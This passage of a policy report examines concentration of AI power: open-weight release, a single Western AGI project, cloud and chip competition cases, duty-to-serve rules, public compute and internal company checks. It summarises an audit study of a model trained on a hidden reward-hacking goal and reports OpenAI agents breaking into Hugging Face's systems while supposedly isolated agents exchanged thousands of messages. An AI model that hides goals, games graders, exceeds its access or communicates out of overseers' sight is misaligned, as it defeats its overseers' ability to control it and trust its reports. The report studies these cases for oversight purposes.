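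Governments, rather than developers, may decide whether models are released openly. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies, including AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. The draft could also restrict the use of "world-leading" language models abroad, according to Ding and Anderson. Such restrictions would reduce the risk of misuse but also give Beijing a say over the open models that people elsewhere use to avoid depending on American companies.

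### The case for a single frontier project

Some people who worry about dangerous AI want to concentrate its development much further. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies eventually carry out the largest training runs together, in a partnership between governments and companies with very tight security. The project would begin with a pilot, grow gradually, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would be the reason to join. He thinks such a project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state.

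Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. If training becomes that expensive, hardly any company could afford it alone, and some of this concentration will happen anyway. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms or distributed training made huge data centres unnecessary.

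Every additional project is another chance for something to go badly wrong, which is a good argument for having only one. If five projects each had a 2% chance of a disastrous accident, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. The calculation assumes the risks are independent and a single project would be as careful as each of the five.

Forethought studies how societies could prepare for advanced AI. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the arguments on both sides and examines three effects of merging the Western projects.

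If Western AI projects merged, their developers would no longer race one another, so they would have less reason to neglect safety. But regulation could also slow them down, and competition has some good effects, since companies look for faults in each other's models. The effect on the race with China could go either way. A larger American lead would leave more time for caution near the end of the race. But China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, and American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause.

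It is also uncertain whether a single AI project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a much more attractive target. Forethought thinks the project's model weights would probably be harder to steal, but that attackers would try harder to steal them.

The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct and much less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. It would also be closer to the government, because a president has more time for one project than for five. Designers could add safeguards, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But unlike a company in a competitive market, the project could survive without serving customers, so it would serve them only as long as its rules required it to.

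Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, though it describes the note as rough and is very unsure of the answer. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a later set of Forethought papers mostly described as work in progress, considers a collaboration between governments instead. Including more governments would give outsiders more of a say, but the governments would still need a way to stop the project from ignoring its own rules once it held the most powerful AI in the world. This risk was the objection to a single Western project that Forethought found hardest to answer.

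### When release is worth the risk

The choice can be written as a simple comparison. Assume that disastrous misuse by outsiders and disastrous abuse by the people who control AI would be equally bad. Publishing a model is then worthwhile if

fall in the chance of abuse × share of its damage that is permanent > rise in the chance of misuse × share of its damage that is permanent.

Both changes are measured against what would happen without open release. The rise in misuse excludes attacks that would have happened anyway, and the fall in abuse includes only abuse of the powers that open weights weaken, which do not include the power to train frontier models. Permanent damage gets extra weight because a society can recover from a great deal if it can correct its mistakes.

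The probabilities in this table are invented. They describe two models, and the last column shows the second model published a year later.

| Invented figures | Set A: modest abilities | Set B: dangerous abilities | Set B, published a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of disastrous misuse | 0.1 percentage points | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Share of its damage that is permanent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
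| Fall in the chance of disastrous abuse by controllers | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Share of its damage that is permanent | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Permanent danger added | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Permanent danger removed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Verdict | Publish | Withhold | Publish |

With the other figures fixed, the verdict on immediate release changes when the rise in misuse passes 0.8 percentage points. No existing test can measure a probability that small. AISI and CAISI can count the steps a model completes on a simulated network, but estimating the chance of a disaster from that count takes a lot of guesswork. Someone who believed that open weights cut the chance of abuse by 3 points would publish even the dangerous model at once, since 3 × 0.8 is 2.4. Two careful people can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

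The last column depends on defenders using the year well. That is plausible for software flaws, which companies can repair, so a delay suits models that are good at hacking. A delay would help much less against a new virus. For a model with dangerous biological abilities, the better choice is to publish a version without them, if the developer can reliably remove them, and otherwise to keep the weights private.

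Open release can't be undone, so a developer has good reason to wait when the estimated dangers of release and of concentrated control are close. But whoever controls the model keeps that control during the delay, and may find a reason to extend the delay. A delay is easier to trust if the developer announces in advance how long it will last and which test results would justify a longer one.

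## What else could limit the power of those who control compute?

Governments can limit the power of compute owners and model developers without making anyone publish a model. They can enforce competition law, require companies to serve customers on equal terms, build public computers, or have outsiders check what AI companies do internally. Competition authorities have been the most active, but by early December 2026 the main European, British and American cases on cloud computing and AI chips had not produced a binding order.

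### What competition law can reach

Competition law mostly protects customers' ability to change providers. An authority can block a merger, forbid a contract that shuts out rivals, or make a dominant company remove obstacles to switching. Being cut off by one provider is less of a threat to a customer who can easily move to another.

Merger control has already stopped one large concentration of power over chips. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to pay $40 billion for Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals use. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, and the companies abandoned it two months later.

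But merger control only applies when companies combine. Google got its quarter of the world's AI compute mainly by designing chips and building data centres, so there was no deal to review. Partnerships can also fall outside merger control. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. Later that year Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers, which gave Nvidia much of the benefit of buying the company.

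### The cloud cases in Europe and Britain

Ordinary competition cases are slow. The EU's case over Google's shopping search began in 2010 and ended in 2024. The Digital Markets Act is meant to be faster. It imposes a fixed set of duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers, and the European Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse first.

In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets*, 2025). The following June it told the companies its preliminary view that both services should, although neither meets the law's usual size thresholds (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's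 and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). AI was part of its reasoning. Leaving a cloud provider is expensive, and The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission called the companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in which provider customers choose.

Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google's cloud and its Gemini models, Maruccia reports in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*. The complaint is self-interested but has some merit. Google owns more AI compute than either Amazon or Microsoft, but the case excludes its cloud because Google sells less cloud computing in Europe.

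The decision is late. In October, Bloomberg's sources expected it in November but said it could be delayed, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech*. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* cites a Reuters report that it was still some weeks away, and suggests it might come in the new year. The companies would then have six months to comply with rules on interoperability, customer lock-in and favouring their own products.

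The EU's Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which for Amazon would be about $64 billion on its 2024 sales. Actual fines have been far smaller, at €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €890 million for Google. The law has also angered President Trump and complicated trade talks, so the European Commission has a political reason to be cautious about enforcing it.

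Britain has relied on persuading cloud companies to change. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that AWS and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the British cloud market and that customers rarely switched providers, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions Around Use*. The group recommended investigating whether the two companies had "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA board chose instead to work with them on voluntary changes. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

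The companies have since connected their data centres with rivals', starting with Google's, and dropped data transfer fees for customers who leave, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. In October the CMA said they could do more, and it has kept the option of opening a formal investigation.

Transfer fees matter to a bank with decades of records, but much less to someone who only wants to move an AI model. Moving the 1,561 gigabytes of Kimi K3 would cost about $140 at nine cents a gigabyte, a common list price. The bigger obstacles are technical. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes how clouds differ in their features and how businesses train their staff on one of them. According to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the CMA asked in November for evidence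 about two such obstacles: the software that controls who may use which machines, and Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. Even if the CMA solved both problems, a large AI developer would still have to find another supplier with enough spare chips.

The CMA is using its binding powers on Microsoft's business software, such as Windows and Office. It has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status and must decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026)). The inquiry group found that Microsoft charges more for its software when customers run it on AWS or Google's cloud. The case could still affect the cloud, because the CMA could act on this finding by treating cloud computing as an "adjacent activity" (Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026)). The CMA also wants to know whether other AI assistants can compete with Microsoft's Copilot inside the software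 people use at work.

### American inquiries into Microsoft and Nvidia

The FTC is asking similar questions about Microsoft, including whether its licensing terms and the AI features in Microsoft 365 lock in customers, according to Kim (2026), in *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook*. The agency's earlier work on cloud companies' investments in AI developers ended in January 2025 with a public, non-binding staff report (FTC (2025)).

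The US Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia bears most directly on the power over scarce chips. NDTV reports that officials have looked into whether Nvidia offered customers more AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, Nvidia was using a shortage of one product to win sales of another. A customer desperate for GPUs would find that offer hard to refuse, so a rival maker of networking equipment could lose the sale even with a better product. The department has also examined Nvidia's purchases of SchedMD and Run:ai, whose software helps manage AI computing.

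These accounts come from the same two unnamed sources as the report of questions about Hugging Face. Trump's ties to Nvidia also raise questions about the investigation's independence. He has disclosed owning Nvidia stock and gave its chief executive a national medal, although there is no sign that he has interfered. China's market regulator also said in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken competition law after buying Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, but the announcement came during a trade dispute with Washington and served as leverage.

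Even if competition cases succeeded and ten clouds competed for business, all ten could refuse the same unpopular customer, each for its own commercial reasons. The customer would have no claim against any of them under competition law.

### A duty to serve on equal terms

American railroads used to give favoured customers secret discounts. Standard Oil got refunds on its own shipments, and sometimes on its competitors' shipments. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 made railroads publish their rates and banned unreasonable favouritism. Telephone companies later came under similar rules.

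The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman want comparable rules for AI. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they examine the supply chain from chips to applications and argue that utility law suits its concentrated layers. A cloud company under a nondiscrimination rule would publish its prices and the order in which it serves customers. If it gave Anthropic a discount for a ten-year commitment, it would have to offer the same discount to anyone else who made that commitment.

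Equal terms don't guarantee access, however. Microsoft's requirement that customers rent at least 1,000 Blackwell chips for a year could apply to everyone and still exclude most start-ups. A rule for oil pipelines could address this. American regulators generally expect a pipeline to keep at least 10% of its capacity for shippers without long-term contracts. The five hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of those served outside customers and 10% of that half were reserved in the same way, small and short-term renters would share about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

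The FTC has recently written such a duty for a company outside AI. The advertising group Publicis is buying LiveRamp, which helps advertisers connect their data, for $2.2 billion. Under a proposed settlement, LiveRamp would have to serve rival agencies on fair and equal terms for five years and keep their confidential data from its new owner, with an independent auditor checking compliance (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Competition Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026)). The settlement also protects customers from retaliation. AI developers have the same worries about cloud providers that can see their sales figures while building competing models, so much of the wording could be reused for those providers.

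Critics object that companies will build less if they have to share, and there is evidence for this. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, studied more than 70 telephone companies in 20 countries and found that access rules reduced investment across the industry and by individual companies. But those rules made incumbents open their networks on regulated terms, usually at regulated prices. A nondiscrimination rule would let a cloud company charge whatever customers will pay, as long as it treats them alike, so it should deter investment less. It would still remove some of the profit a company can make by favouring its own models. During a chip shortage, even a small fall in construction would hurt the start-ups the rule is meant to help, which is a reason to limit it to the largest providers.

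The objection about safety is more serious. A cloud company must be able to stop serving a criminal, and a developer may have good reasons to withhold a model that is very good at hacking. American telephone regulators faced a similar problem. AT&T banned customers from attaching other companies' devices to its lines, claiming that they could damage the network. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to telephones. The commission later set technical standards that any manufacturer could meet, so the network was still protected from harmful devices, but AT&T no longer decided which devices were harmful.

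An AI provider could work under similar rules. It could refuse customers under published criteria, give reasons and allow a quick appeal to an outside body. In an emergency it could suspend a customer immediately and justify the decision afterwards. Amazon could still have suspended Parler over posts inciting violence, but not merely for "otherwise objectionable" content. OpenAI would have had to persuade the outside body that it was dropping Cursor because it distrusted SpaceX, not to weaken a competitor.

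For the most dangerous models, the outside body should be slow to overrule a refusal, since a mistake could be irreversible. It could still check whether the developer applied the same criteria to friends and rivals. A duty to serve also does not affect what a model tells its users.

### Separating clouds from models

Narechania and Sitaraman also propose separation, which would stop a company from both owning a cloud and competing with the cloud's customers. Amazon could rent chips to Anthropic, for example, but could not sell its own models. A cloud company with no models would gain nothing by denying a developer chips, and it would have less use for what it learned about that developer's business.

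Separation rules have long had loopholes. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, mainly to stop them from favouring their own coal. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a company in which it merely held shares. An AI rule with the same gap would forbid Amazon's own models but allow its stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, though those stakes probably matter more.

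A strict rule would have drawbacks. Google is Nvidia's strongest competitor in AI chips partly because it designed its chips for its own services and models, so splitting its cloud from its AI research could weaken the only large alternative to Nvidia. Developers would also lose their richest investors, and some might not survive. Firewalls like those in the LiveRamp settlement would do less damage, but they depend on an auditor noticing when information leaks. A breakup would need far less supervision once complete, but the newly independent developer would keep all its power over its own users.

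### How much compute do governments have?

Public compute gives researchers and small companies a supplier that doesn't compete with them. In January 2024, the United States launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers time on government supercomputers and on services that companies donate. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version, which is about what the five hyperscalers spent on capital investment per day in the third quarter of 2026.

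The table shows some of the largest public schemes in H100-equivalents, based on the chip counts their sponsors have announced. A Blackwell chip counts as 2.3 H100s, and India's mix of chips is assumed to average one H100 per chip.

| Scheme | Chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER, Germany (an EU AI factory) | about 24,000 | 24,000 | 1.4% |
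| IndiaAI Mission | about 38,000 | 38,000 | 2.2% |
| One planned EU gigafactory | about 100,000 | 230,000 | 13% |
| Solstice, United States (planned with Oracle and Nvidia) | 100,000 | 230,000 | 13% |

The EU's AI factories combine supercomputers with technical help for start-ups and researchers. The Commission has planned up to five much larger gigafactories, paid for with public and private money. If all five opened with Blackwell chips, they would have about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. In India's scheme, private companies own the chips and the government subsidises the rent. Researchers and start-ups pay about 65 rupees an hour, which is less than a dollar. This saves them a lot of money, but the owners could still leave the scheme when their contracts end.

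Even the existing machines could do valuable work. At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier, JUPITER's chips would need about nine days for the final training run of a model like Kimi K2.5, but more than two years for a run the size of Grok 4's. In practice neither run would get the whole machine, because climate scientists and many others use it too. JUPITER could also hold hundreds of copies of an open model for researchers to test, so public compute can support independent scrutiny of AI well before it can compete at the frontier.

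### Could a government abuse its own compute?

Government ownership doesn't make a computer available to the public. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips that are roughly as fast as H100s for AI work, and it is used mainly to maintain American nuclear weapons. A government could also switch a research computer to surveillance or propaganda, and nobody outside the government would have the market power to stop it.

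A more likely abuse is quietly refusing computing time to researchers whose work annoys the government. Whoever allocates the time can do this because they become the gatekeeper, as Lovén warned. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation, which leads the National AI Research Resource, began cancelling grants for research on misinformation and diversity because they no longer fitted its priorities. The same agency could refuse computing time to a team studying political bias in AI, and the team might never learn the real reason.

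Independent committees could award computing time under published criteria, and the operator could promise not to withdraw it halfway through a project except for misuse. Several separately run centres would be safer than one national machine. Europe has some of this protection because its AI factories are in many countries, though a researcher turned away in her own country may have little chance in another. Lovén adds that national AI programmes tend to fall under the influence of favoured domestic suppliers. If a government owned its chips but used Nvidia's software and a national champion's models, the public would still depend on much the same companies.

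These programmes are currently too small to give any government much new power over society. They would be more worrying at the scale of the single Western project that Forethought examined. For now, governments can do more harm by giving orders to private companies, as Anthropic's foreign customers have experienced.

### Checks inside AI companies

None of the measures described so far would stop a developer from secretly slanting its own model. Preventing this requires rules about who can change the model and evidence outsiders can check.

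A developer can start by publishing the instructions it gives its models. OpenAI publishes a long document on how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude and the standing instructions in its apps. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025, but the old instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler that July were in a separate piece of code. Publication helps only if it covers all the instructions a developer gives its model.

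Outsiders also need proof that the published version is the one in use. Apple has built a system that provides this proof for some of its AI features. It publishes the software that runs on its servers, and an iPhone will send data only to a server that can prove it is running a published version. A similar system could reveal secret edits to a chatbot's instructions, but it could not reveal a slant the developer trained into the weights.

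Finding a loyalty trained into a model takes an audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting known errors in the system that graded its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the goal, while the team that could only talk to the model did not. Auditors may therefore need much deeper access than an ordinary customer has. The test was easier than a real case would be, because the teams knew they were looking for something and nobody was trying to mislead them.

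Logs could make it harder for insiders to misuse a model, such as to plan the kind of takeover that Davidson and his co-authors fear. If a company recorded everything its staff asked its most capable systems to do, and executives could not delete the records, a plotter would have to leave evidence or work without the best AI. The logs only help if someone reads them, and a security team that reports to the chief executive may hesitate to investigate him, so an outside body should be able to read them too. The logs would contain trade secrets and private messages, which is a good reason to restrict who can open them.

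A company can also require two people to approve any change to a model's instructions or training goals. If each reviewer had a 10% chance of approving an abusive change, two independent reviewers would both approve it only 1% of the time. But reviewers with the same boss aren't independent, because an order from a senior executive could make both approve the change.

A company board's formal authority over its chief executive is also weak if the staff, the investors and the supplier of the chips all prefer the executive to the board. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him.

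### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

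An evaluator who works inside a company can see things that a tester with a finished model can't, such as how staff use unreleased models. This protects the public less if the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and approves their reports, because they will find it hard to publish anything that embarrasses the company.

An investigation from before the pledges gives some idea of what outsiders can find. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, METR, a research group that tests AI models, examined what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. That is far more detail than the public usually gets about a company's internal systems. But METR was studying the agents' conduct after an accident,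 and nobody had asked it to find out whether an executive was misusing them.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reports, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five hyperscalers, did not sign.

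There is little public evidence that anyone has carried out these promises. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The appointment doesn't show that an auditor has examined anything. Better evidence would be a published report that listed the evaluators, the systems and records they had seen, and anything the company had refused to show them. The accord also gives the White House an informal role in supervising companies it has already fought in court, so a credible auditor would need to be independent of both the government and the companies.
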